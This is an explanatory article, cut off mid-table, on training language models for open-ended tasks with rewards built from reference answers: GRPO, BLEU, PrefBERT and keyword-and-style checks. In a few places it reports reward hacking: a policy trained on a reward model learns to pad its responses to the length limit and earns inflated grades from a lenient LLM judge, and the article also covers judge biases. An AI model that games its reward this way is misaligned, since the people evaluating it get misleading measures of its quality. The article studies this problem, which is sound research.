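# Training open-ended generation with verifiable and reference-derived rewards

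## Why open-ended answers are hard to reward

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses to a prompt, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm changes the model's parameters to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and each response sampled from it a rollout. Scoring has to take little time and compute because training runs are large. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained one model for 10,400 steps with 512 rollouts in each, more than five million in all (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

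In mathematics and programming, a fixed program can grade a model's responses, and training on those grades is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Most of what people ask language models for, such as advice, explanations, letters and stories, is open-ended, meaning that many responses would do and there is no single correct answer for a program to look up. Work mostly from 2025 and 2026 tries to extend RLVR to these tasks by comparing each rollout (a response the model generates during training) with a reference response, or "reference", which is a good example answer to the same prompt. Researchers disagree about what to compare and whether a reference helps at all.

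### A reward that a program can check

One example prompt is "What is the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 40?", with an added instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. A program finds the box, compares its contents with the stored answer, 820, and returns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The working does not affect the reward, so a rollout that makes twenty pairs of 41 gets the same reward as one that adds the numbers one by one if both arrive at 820. For code, the program runs the rollout against a set of tests.

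*Tülu 3* (2024), which documents an open training recipe, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR). The team used about 30,000 prompts, half of them maths problems and half instructions with constraints that a program can test. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero almost entirely with verifiable rewards, and the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

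The check can miss correct answers, because models often ignored the requested answer format. Tülu 3 found that looking for the final answer in three ways instead of one could raise the measured score on a standard maths benchmark by up to 10 points. A better parser fixes these errors, and the check still tests whether the answer is right, which is what the trainer cares about.

### Eight rollouts through GRPO

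Most methods in this area use rewards to update the model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, about as large as the model being trained, to predict the expected reward, and reinforces responses whose reward exceeds the prediction. GRPO replaces the second network's prediction with the average reward of several responses sampled for the same prompt.

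Suppose the policy attempts the sum eight times and two rollouts reach 820. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, so the group mean is 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how far rewards typically lie from the mean, is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each rollout's advantage is its distance from the mean in units of that standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}$$

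The two correct rollouts each get an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and the six wrong ones each get (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Every token (a word or piece of a word) gets its rollout's advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set ratio in one update.

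If all eight rollouts are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that for right-or-wrong rewards the update scales exactly with the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The multiplier is 0.50 when four of eight rollouts are correct, 0.43 for two, 0.33 for one and 0 for none. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight rollouts fail about two times in three. On a collection of 215,608 maths problems with known solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of all-right or all-wrong groups at 44% for groups of eight. Some trainers discard these groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for example, keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

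GRPO's formula doesn't require rewards of 0 and 1, so researchers can use it with almost any scoring rule. But with graded scores, dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences. Say four rollouts score 0.70 and four score 0.72. The mean is 0.71, the standard deviation is 0.01, and the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if four rollouts had been wrong and four right. The gap of 0.02 has the same effect on the update as a gap of 1, whether it reflects quality or noise in the scoring rule. *AgentMath* (2025) adds a small constant to the denominator for numerical stability, which dampens the effect only if the constant is not tiny compared with the standard deviation. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division.

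The objective also includes a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, here the policy from a frozen copy of an earlier model, usually the one training started from. This copy is called the "reference model", but it is unrelated to reference responses. For each token, GRPO estimates the divergence as ρ − ln ρ − 1, where ρ is the frozen copy's probability for the token divided by the policy's. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If the policy has doubled a token's probability from 0.25 to 0.5, then ρ is 0.5 and the estimate is about 0.19. A coefficient β sets the penalty's weight, which is 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*. *Reasoning Curriculum* drops the penalty to encourage exploration.

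A weak penalty on policy drift is easiest to defend when the reward stays correct however far the policy drifts. Even then, drift can hurt performance. The Tülu 3 team saw average scores across their benchmarks fall as the policy drifted. The case for a penalty looks stronger when the reward is imperfect, because drift can also lead the policy to responses that the reward misjudges. Researchers have not settled on using one, however. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained on open-ended prompts with no penalty (β = 0) and still got large gains.

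### One prompt, many good answers

Instead of a sum, the prompt might ask the model to explain a diagnosis to a worried patient. The reference answer might be: "The scan shows a small cyst on your kidney. It is not cancer, and it does not need treatment." One rollout might say: "Good news: what we found is a harmless pocket of fluid, so nothing has to be done." Another might say: "The scan shows a small cyst on your kidney. It is cancer, and it does need treatment."

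Exact matching gives both rollouts 0. It would do the same for nearly every rollout, so nearly every group would provide no training signal and training would stall. Counting shared words is worse for this pair because it favors the dangerous rollout. Both rollouts are 17 words long, and the dangerous one shares all 17 with the reference because it is the reference with "not" removed twice. The kind and accurate one shares only "is" and "a".

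Loosening the match to accept paraphrases does not solve the problem, because a good open-ended response usually has to do several things at once. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, give the example of a reply to a harmful request, which should explain the risk, refuse, cite the relevant rule and offer a safer alternative. Such a reply has no single final answer for a program to check. Fluent prose can also hide a plain error. In one of the paper's examples, the question was whether Facebook's parent company had changed its name. A small model fine-tuned on reference answers answered correctly in one sentence, while versions trained with rewards from word overlap or a learned reward model wrote long, confident paragraphs saying it had not.

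Leaving such tasks out of training can also leave a model weak at them. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero performed poorly at writing and open-domain question answering despite its gains in mathematics. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), treats every learned score for open-ended work as a proxy, because the quality of such work depends on context, preferences and sometimes consequences that appear much later.

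### Fine-tuning, reward models and judges

The simplest thing to do with a reference is to copy it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the policy to reproduce the reference token by token, by minimizing

$$-\sum_{t} \log \pi(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})$$

where x is the prompt, z the reference, and π the probability that the policy assigns to each next token given the ones before it. The signal is dense and cheap. It is also indiscriminate: the loss has no term to mark the "not" in "not cancer" as more important than the "and" that follows. And because the policy always sees the reference's own earlier tokens during training, it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. *DeepSeekMath* puts SFT and GRPO in a common form in which both add up the same kind of per-token gradient. In SFT the text comes from a dataset and every token has weight 1. In GRPO the text comes from the policy and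 the weight is essentially the advantage, which can be negative, so GRPO can push the policy away from a bad answer and SFT cannot.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the checking program with a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number. It is trained on pairs of responses, with the better one labeled, to give the better response the higher number. It can then score any response to any prompt without a reference answer. The labels can come from a language model instead of people. For its helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek had one of its earlier language models compare each pair four times in random order, dropped pairs without a clear winner, balanced the lengths of winners and losers, and ended with 66,000 pairs. It then used preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use risked reward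 hacking, where the measured reward rises but the responses don't improve.

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to grade responses. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three set-ups: choosing between two responses, scoring one response alone, and grading with a reference solution. GPT-4's choices agreed with people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But in the same study, when two similar answers swapped places, GPT-4's verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases. Padding an answer with a reworded copy of its own list fooled two weaker judges 91% of the time and GPT-4 9% of the time. On ten maths questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a reference solution and in 3 of 20 with one. These figures describe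 models from 2023, but the same biases come up again in nearly every later method that relies on a judge.

### What a reference is

A reference is used like the stored answer 820, but it is a weaker standard because it is only one of many acceptable responses, while the sum has a single right answer. A rollout that differs from the reference may be worse, equally good or better, and comparing the two is not enough to determine which.

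People wrote many of the early references, but stronger models now write most of those in the RL experiments. Jiang and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from existing instruction-tuning collections, had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write a new response to each, and used 10,000 of the pairs for reinforcement learning. Generating another 20,000 responses, enough to give each of those 10,000 prompts three references, cost an estimated $8.33. The low price makes the approach practical, but the "good example" is then whatever a small commercial model produced, including its layout habits and errors. More references per prompt help only up to a point. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) give the difficulty of collecting references diverse enough to cover the valid outputs as one reason evaluation of chat models moved away from references altogether.

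### How researchers score the results

Six benchmarks carry most of the evidence on open-ended training.

| Benchmark | Size | Grader | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 instructions | LLM judge, against GPT-4 Turbo | Length-controlled win rate; 50% is parity |
| Arena-Hard | 500 prompts | LLM judge, against GPT-4-0314 | Win rate; 50% is parity |
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn questions | LLM judge, one answer at a time | 1 to 10 |
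| IFEval | 541 prompts | Program | Share of prompts, or of single instructions, obeyed |
| FollowBench | 820 prompts | Program and LLM judge | Share of responses meeting every constraint |
| HealthBench | 5,000 conversations | LLM judge with physicians' rubrics | Share of available points |

AlpacaEval 2 uses a judge to compare the tested model's response with one from GPT-4 Turbo, a model from late 2023. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model. Response length badly distorted this number. Dubois and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo against its own standard answers, and its win rate was 22.9% when they asked for concise responses and 64.3% when they asked for detailed ones. Their correction fits a regression that predicts the judge's preference from which model wrote the response, the difference in length, and the difficulty of the instruction. It then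 sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate. This narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%, but *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) still moved one model's corrected score from 23% to 29% by changing the requested length.

Arena-Hard uses a similar method on harder prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, 2024) filtered 200,000 user prompts down to 500 and showed the judge each pair of responses in both orders. Most of the remaining prompts are technical problems, so a high score is weak evidence that a model writes good poems or condolences. MT-Bench is broader and much smaller. In one of its items, the model writes a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrites it so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

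Instruction-following benchmarks measure whether a model follows instructions more than how good its answer is. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built IFEval from 25 types of instruction that a program can verify, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning a keyword three times. A dull essay of 401 words would pass the length check. *FollowBench* (2023) adds constraints on content, situation, style, format and example one at a time, up to five, to find the level at which a model starts to fail. HealthBench comes closest to testing how a model answers a worried patient. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, which is a list of weighted criteria that a response meets or fails. A subset of 1,000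 harder cases serves as a separate test.

Scores from different papers are rarely comparable. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as their judge and Yin and colleagues used Qwen2-72B-Instruct, so a 40% win rate doesn't mean the same thing in both papers. On IFEval, Jiang and colleagues count a prompt as passed only if the response follows all of its instructions under strict checking, while *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages four stricter and looser versions of the score. Averages across benchmarks can also mislead. Jiang and colleagues' "open-ended average" combines an MT-Bench score out of ten with four percentages, so a full extra point on MT-Bench, a large improvement, raises the average by only 0.2.

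### Five ways to get a reward

Researchers have proposed five sources of reward for open-ended tasks. Word-overlap methods score a rollout by the words and phrases it shares with the reference. Reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards (RLVRR), Jiang and colleagues' method, checks separately whether a rollout covers the reference's key content and whether it resembles the reference in length and layout. Likelihood methods have the policy reason first, then reward it according to the probability it then assigns to the reference. Reference-guided judging gives an LLM judge the reference, or a rubric made from it, and uses the judge's grade as the reward. Researchers who think references are unnecessary train against a learned reward model that takes only the prompt and response as input.

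## Rewarding word overlap with a reference

The way to turn a reference into a reward that takes the least compute is to count how many of its words and phrases a rollout repeats. The comparison takes about a millisecond and needs no preference data. Two good answers can use different words, but a reward only has to rank rollouts correctly more often than not over thousands of prompts. If a strong writer produced the reference, a response that shares many phrases with it probably has the right facts, language and layout. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this approach, using a metric that most researchers had dismissed for open-ended text.

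### Computing the overlap

That metric is BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy), which translation researchers have used since 2002 to compare machine translations with human ones. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, for n from 1 to 4. The precision pₙ is the share of the rollout's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A repeated n-gram counts only as often as the reference contains it, so writing "cyst cyst cyst" earns credit for one "cyst". BLEU takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

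$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} \tfrac{1}{4} \log p_n\right), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Here c is the length of the rollout and r is the length of the reference. Without the penalty, a rollout containing only one phrase copied from the reference would get a perfect score.

The kidney example from the previous section shows how BLEU is calculated. The reference has 19 words. The dangerous rollout repeats it with "not" removed in two places, so it has 17. Ignoring capitals and punctuation, all 17 of its words match, as do 14 of its 16 two-word runs, 11 of its 15 three-word runs and 9 of its 14 four-word runs. The geometric mean of these four fractions is 0.80, the brevity penalty is e^(1 − 19/17) ≈ 0.89, and BLEU is 0.71. The accurate rollout, which calls the cyst "a harmless pocket of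 fluid", shares no run of two or more words with the reference, so its BLEU is 0. Implementations usually smooth the zeros, which raises the score slightly.

BLEU can use several references. It credits an n-gram if any of them contains it, and r is the length of the reference closest in length to the rollout. Suppose the trainer adds a second reference: "Good news: the scan found a harmless pocket of fluid, and nothing has to be done." The accurate rollout's score rises from 0 to 0.48, but the dangerous one's also rises, from 0.71 to 0.80, because the new reference is shorter and the brevity penalty disappears. More references help BLEU credit paraphrases, but they don't help it detect a missing "not". The example somewhat overstates this problem, since a policy rarely produces the reference with its negations deleted.

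The same experiments also involve two related metrics, ROUGE and BERTScore. ROUGE, from summarization research, emphasizes recall, the share of the reference that the rollout covers. One version, ROUGE-L, uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It combines precision and recall into a score, which is 0.94 for the dangerous rollout and 0.06 for the accurate one. BERTScore compares vectors from a language model instead of requiring exact matches, so "harmless" can get partial credit for matching "not cancer".

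### Early attempts in translation and summarization

Researchers began using these metrics as rewards about ten years ago. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) wanted to fix two faults of SFT. Models got no practice at recovering from mistakes, and the training loss differed from the metric researchers reported. Reinforcement learning addressed both faults, but starting it from a random policy was hopeless with a vocabulary of around 10,000 words, and the team never got the plain algorithm to converge.

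The MIXER method began with ordinary supervised training. It then switched the last two or three words of each sentence to reinforcement learning, and extended this a few words at a time back to the first word. Compared with supervised training, BLEU on German–English translation rose from 17.7 to 20.7 (on a scale of 0 to 100), and ROUGE-2, which counts matching two-word runs, rose from 13.0 to 16.2 on headline writing. But training on ROUGE also lowered the headlines' BLEU score from 8.2 to 5.8. This was an early warning, because a real improvement should have raised both metrics.

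Minimum risk training, which Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, brought to neural translation, is closer to what GRPO does now. For each source sentence it samples up to 100 candidate translations, scores each against the reference, and minimizes the expected loss

$$\sum_{y} Q(y \mid x)\, \Delta(y, z)$$

where Δ is the negative BLEU of candidate y against reference z, and Q is the model's probability for y, flattened and rescaled to sum to 1 over the sample. In the paper's small example, three candidates have losses of −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has a risk of −0.50, and moving the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 lowers it to −0.83. The gradient weights each candidate by the difference between its loss and the sample's average, much as GRPO subtracts the group mean.

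Chinese–English BLEU rose by as much as 7.2 points. Two human evaluators compared 100 pairs of translations and judged the new one better in about 54% of cases and worse in about 23%. With the same architecture, English–French and English–German gained only about 1.5 points. Shen and colleagues suggest that Chinese–English gained more because its data had four references per sentence, where the other sets had one, and because Chinese is further from English than French and German are.

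Rewarding word overlap worked less well for summarization. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) trained a news summarizer with ROUGE-L as the reward. It got the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores of the paper's models on CNN and Daily Mail articles, but human raters gave it 4.18 out of 10 for readability, against 6.76 for the supervised version. One summary with an unusually high ROUGE score trailed off into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." Using ROUGE-2 as the reward instead produced summaries that ran to the length limit and often stopped mid-sentence. Combining the reward with the supervised loss raised readability to 7.04 and kept ROUGE above the supervised model's.

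By then researchers had several reasons to give up on the approach. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) got competitive results with it but noted that training was unstable, particularly with deep models and large datasets. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) adds that reinforcement learning rarely improved on strong baselines, and that in one well-known case BLEU gains did not show up in human evaluation. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) found a more basic problem. ROUGE tracks human judgment well when it ranks whole systems by their average scores, but reinforcement learning depends on scores for individual summaries, and on 2,500 of these ROUGE could hardly pick out the ones people liked. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) then reported that people preferred summaries optimized for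 a learned reward model over summaries optimized for ROUGE, and reward models became the standard choice.

### BLEU against human preferences

Chang and colleagues revisited the question, arguing that base models, references and training algorithms had all improved. They first tested BLEU without training anything. They took 889 comparisons, excluding ties, from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They had newer models write references for each prompt, then checked how often the answer with the higher BLEU score was the one the person had chosen.

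With five references, BLEU picked the same answer 74.2% of the time. Always picking the longer answer gets 65.1%, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters gets 76.7%. For a 27-billion-parameter reward model, the paper gives 75.6% in the introduction and 77.6% in the body, so BLEU trails it by either 1.4 or 3.4 points. Each rate has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so the smaller gap is negligible and the larger one is modest. Neither n-gram precision nor the brevity penalty did well alone. Averaging BLEU with a reward model's score did better than either BLEU or the reward model, which suggests that they capture different things.

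BLEU partly measures instruction-following. One user asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The answer with both language labels and the right figure, 6.1 billion, scored 0.18, and the other answer scored 0.10. Another user asked for a verdict on financial advice as a JSON object with two named fields. The answer in that format scored 8.7 on the 100-point scale, and one in ordinary prose scored 2.7. These scores are low, but GRPO uses only the differences within a group.

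On a larger set of 18,219 comparisons, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code and did poorly on maths and reasoning. This is an example of the paraphrase problem, because "x = 1/2" and "x = 0.5" are the same answer but share only "x =". The standard BLEU tokenizer also handles equations badly, along with languages that don't put spaces between words. This weakness hardly matters for maths, where a program can check the answer, but it matters more for explanations or advice that contain some reasoning, which no program can check.

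The 74.2% figure also may not carry over to training. Arena pairs come from two different models, often of quite different strength, whereas GRPO requires ranking several attempts by the same policy, which are more alike and presumably harder to tell apart.

### BLEU as the training reward

For training, Chang and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, from the Tülu 3 collection. People wrote 45% of the references and language models wrote the rest. They ran each base model (one pretrained on text but not yet trained as an assistant) on all the prompts and kept the 5,000 where its responses had the lowest BLEU. They then trained with GRPO for one pass over these prompts, with eight rollouts per prompt.

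The table shows average scores over MT-Bench, two versions of Arena-Hard, and WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult queries from real users. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge for all of them. Alibaba develops the Qwen2.5 model family, and Meta develops Llama 3.1.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
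| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, 8B reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| SFT, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Developer's own assistant version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

The paper bases its headline claim on the 7B column, where training with BLEU improves the score by 10.3 points, compared with 11.6 for a reward model and 5.7 for SFT on the same 5,000 references. The random-reward row shows that GRPO training doesn't produce this gain with just any reward. On the 3B model, BLEU achieves only about 60% of the reward model's gain. On Llama, BLEU slightly outperforms the reward model, but a single pass of SFT beats both. Llama also started from a different point because it could barely handle chat prompts, so the team first fine-tuned it on all 50,000 examples. The "None" row shows its score after that fine-tuning.

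The SFT comparison depends heavily on how long SFT runs. One pass over 5,000 examples involves far fewer updates than GRPO makes. With the same number of updates, SFT beat BLEU by 1.2 points on the 7B model and 3.9 on the 3B, and trailed it by 0.1 on Llama. Chang and colleagues reasonably say that the two procedures are too different for a strictly fair comparison. Still, SFT uses the same references without generating eight rollouts per prompt. The benchmark averages are fairly good evidence that BLEU can replace a reward model, but only weak evidence that it beats SFT on the references.

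The choice of prompts also mattered. In runs with 1,000 prompts on the 7B model, training on the hardest prompts gave an average score of 45.3, compared with 40.7 for random prompts and 33.4 for the easiest, which is below the untrained model. This is probably because low BLEU scores mark prompts that the base model wasn't really answering. For instance, when asked for headlines about bio-energy, the untrained model produced a programming question about fruit baskets with some Korean mixed in. Word overlap works well for telling an answer from a non-answer, but it may be much less useful for telling a good answer from a slightly better one. These benchmark averages can't separate the two kinds of gain.

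The preference study's results also did not reliably predict how well a metric would work as a training reward. The average of BLEU and a reward model had agreed with people better than BLEU did, but training on it gave a slightly lower score, 43.9 against 45.3. BERTScore with five references reached 44.2. Requiring the BLEU-trained model to reason before answering, which helps so much in maths, cut its average to 38.6. Jiang and colleagues also got a less favorable result for BLEU when they compared it with their own method, RLVRR.

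### Factual accuracy and human ratings

The factuality test is better evidence that models learn more than format from a BLEU reward. Chang and colleagues used VeriScore, which extracts the checkable claims from a response and looks for support in web search results. The score depends on both the share of claims that are supported and whether the response makes enough supported claims, so a model can't score well by saying almost nothing.

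| Test set | SFT | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA (recent facts) | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| AskHistorians (history questions) | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |

The BLEU-trained model was about level with the reward model on the first set and ahead by 2.0 and 3.7 points on the others. Its claims were also more often supported on all three. This makes sense because names, dates and numbers have the fewest synonyms of anything in a reference, so a rollout that gets them wrong matches fewer n-grams. But the margins are small, the test covers only the 7B model, and two of the three sets had only 100 questions. VeriScore also doesn't check whether claims answer the question. When asked for the age of the oldest verified living person, all three models named Kane Tanaka, and each gave a different wrong birth date.

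In the human evaluation, two annotators compared 120 pairs of responses from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained 7B models. Both had co-authored the paper, but they had not seen any outputs before and did not know which model wrote each response. One rated the BLEU-trained model's response as better or tied in 67.5% of pairs and the other in 52.5%. The second annotator preferred the reward-model-trained model's response in the remaining 47.5%, so the BLEU-trained model had more outright wins only if fewer than 5% of pairs were ties. Where both annotators had a clear preference, their agreement was only fair (a Cohen's kappa of 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The result is consistent with the two models being about equally good, but the evaluation couldn't have detected a moderate difference.

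### Learning the similarity measure

One way to address the paraphrase problem is to keep the reference and train a network to compare responses with it. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) built such a network, PrefBERT, in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*. It has 150 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as the reward model they compared it with.

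The training data consists of about 19,000 triples, each with a reference, a response, and a rating from 1 to 5 of the response's quality against the reference. The team rescaled each rating s to (s − 1)/4, so that a 4 becomes 0.75. PrefBERT reads the reference and the response as one string with a separator between them and condenses the pair into a single vector h. The reward is

$$\hat r = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

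where w and b are learned weights and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimizes the squared difference between this prediction and the rescaled rating. In principle such a network can learn that "harmless pocket of fluid" matches "cyst, not cancer", and that dropping "not" is a disaster. The prompt is not part of the input, however. If a user asks for two sentences, PrefBERT has no information about that beyond the length of the reference.

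Li and colleagues then ran GRPO on about 29,500 prompts from three sources: questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, instructions with answers from an early OpenAI model, and web documents with instructions written to fit them. They started from versions of Qwen2.5 already trained as assistants. GPT-4 graded the responses from 1 to 5 with access to the reference, and four authors graded responses to a sample of 150 prompts without knowing which model had written each one. The table gives the results for the 3B model.

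| Training | GPT-4 grade | Human grade | Words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| GRPO, ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| GRPO, BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| GRPO, PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| GRPO, reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| SFT | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

In GPT-4's grades, training with PrefBERT works as well as training with the reward model, while both word-overlap rewards make the policy worse than it was before training. The drop is larger for the 1.5B model, from 3.21 to 2.62 with ROUGE-L and 2.47 with BERTScore. The human grades suggest that GPT-4 was too lenient on the model trained with the reward model, which had learned to write until it hit the length limit, a habit people disliked. Responses from the model trained with PrefBERT grew by only a third.

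PrefBERT's lead in the human grades is less secure than the paper suggests. Its overall grade of 3.36 is only 0.05 above ROUGE-L's, and it is lower than the grades the paper lists for each of the three prompt sources (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5), so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. The share of responses graded 4 or higher shows a clearer lead, 51% against 42%, but has the same inconsistency. Training with PrefBERT also raised the share of responses containing headings, lists and similar markup from 29% to 81%.

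One of the paper's examples also raises doubt about factual accuracy. For the prompt "Who is Jagadeesh Kanna?", the reference describes a film actor and director, but the PrefBERT-trained model described the founder of an online furniture business. The paper praises the depth of that answer. One example proves little, but a network that rates general quality can fail to penalize an error that would lower a response's BLEU score by reducing its n-gram overlap with the reference. Li and colleagues did not run a factuality test like the one in *BLEUBERI*.

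Rewarding BERTScore raised a 7B model's average by about ten points in Chang et al. but lowered the grades of both models in Li et al. Differences in the initial models and the references probably explain much of this. Chang and colleagues trained base models on prompts the models were failing, with references better than anything the models wrote. Li and colleagues trained finished assistants on references that included casual Reddit answers. SFT on the same references cut the 3B model's grade by a full point, so writing more like them evidently did not improve the model. If this explanation is right, word overlap is an adequate reward while the policy writes worse than its references but becomes harmful once the policy writes better than they do.

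## Rewarding the reference's key content and style separately

Repeating "on your" from the reference raises a rollout's BLEU score as much as repeating "not cancer". RLVRR, Jiang and colleagues' method, bases the reward on the small part of a reference that contains its key content, and scores layout separately.

Jiang and colleagues, at Huawei and City University of Hong Kong, started from an analogy with maths. A stored answer such as 820 gives training one fixed point, which they call a verifiable "dot". The policy can try any line of reasoning, and the dot keeps it from drifting into unproductive ones. For open-ended responses, they replace the dot with a "reward chain", a series of smaller pieces that a program can look for. They want to combine the exploration of reinforcement learning with the detailed guidance that SFT takes from a reference.

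### Building the checks

The method uses GPT-4o-mini only before training. For each prompt, GPT-4o-mini reads the question alone and lists the key points that an answer has to address. It then reads a reference and picks out keywords for each key point. Each keyword has fewer than three words and should express a fact, concept or entity that matters for judging the answer. Together the keywords make up about 15% of the reference. Listing the key points first makes an incidental remark in the reference less likely to become a requirement. GPT-4o-mini repeats the keyword step for three references per prompt, which gives a rollout three wordings to match.

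For style, GPT-4o-mini reads one reference and lists three to six measurable features of its presentation, such as word count, number of paragraphs, headings, lists or bold text. It is instructed to ignore the facts and tolerate small variations. For each feature, it writes a short Python function that returns true or false for any response, and it assigns the functions weights that sum to 1. No function checks tone. Jiang and colleagues argue that the content reward captures tone implicitly, but this seems optimistic because that reward relies on a list of keywords.

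The team then ran each reference through its own checks, which it should pass, and discarded prompts whose reference scored below 0.7 on both content and style.

During training, scoring needs only text searches and the Python functions. For each key point m, a search lists the keywords that occur in reference i and those that occur in the rollout, in order of appearance and with repeats. If these lists are $K_i^m$ and $K_y^m$, the content reward is

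$$r_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_i \frac{\text{LCS}(K_i^m, K_y^m)}{\max(|K_i^m|, |K_y^m|)}$$

where M is the number of key points and LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the same measure that ROUGE-L applies to whole texts. Because the denominator is the length of the longer list, a rollout loses credit for leaving keywords out and also for repeating them. The maximum applies to each key point separately, so a rollout can follow one reference on the diagnosis and another on the treatment.

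The style reward is the total weight of the checks that the rollout passes, and the final reward is the plain average of content and style:

$$r_s = \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n c_n(y), \qquad r = \frac{r_c + r_s}{2}$$

Here $c_n(y)$ is 1 if rollout y passes check n and 0 if it fails.

### Scoring three answers to the worried patient

The kidney example shows how the parts fit together. The original reference was "The scan shows a small cyst on your kidney. It is not cancer, and it does not need treatment." The additional one was "Good news: the scan found a harmless pocket of fluid, and nothing has to be done." A real run would use three references, but two are enough here. Suppose GPT-4o-mini finds three key points and these keywords:

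| Key point | Original reference | Additional reference |
|---|---|---|
| What the scan found | small cyst, kidney | fluid |
| Whether it is dangerous | not cancer | harmless |
| What happens next | not need, treatment | nothing |

Suppose it also writes three style checks from the original reference: 12 to 26 words (weight 0.4), one paragraph (0.3), and no headings or lists (0.3).

The paraphrase from earlier says, "Good news: what we found is a harmless pocket of fluid, so nothing has to be done." The dangerous answer, also from earlier, is the original reference with "not" removed in two places. A new, longer answer says, "You have a small cyst. Cysts like this are common, and this one is not cancer. It does not need treatment, and if it ever grows, treatment is simple."

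The longer answer mentions "small cyst" but not "kidney", so it gets 1/2 for what the scan found. It gets 1 for "not cancer". For what happens next, its list is "not need, treatment, treatment". Two of these match in order and the longer list has three entries, so it gets 2/3. Its content reward is (0.5 + 1 + 0.67)/3 ≈ 0.72. At 29 words it fails the length check, so its style reward is 0.6 and its final reward is 0.66.

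| Rollout | Found | Dangerous | Next | Content | Style | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
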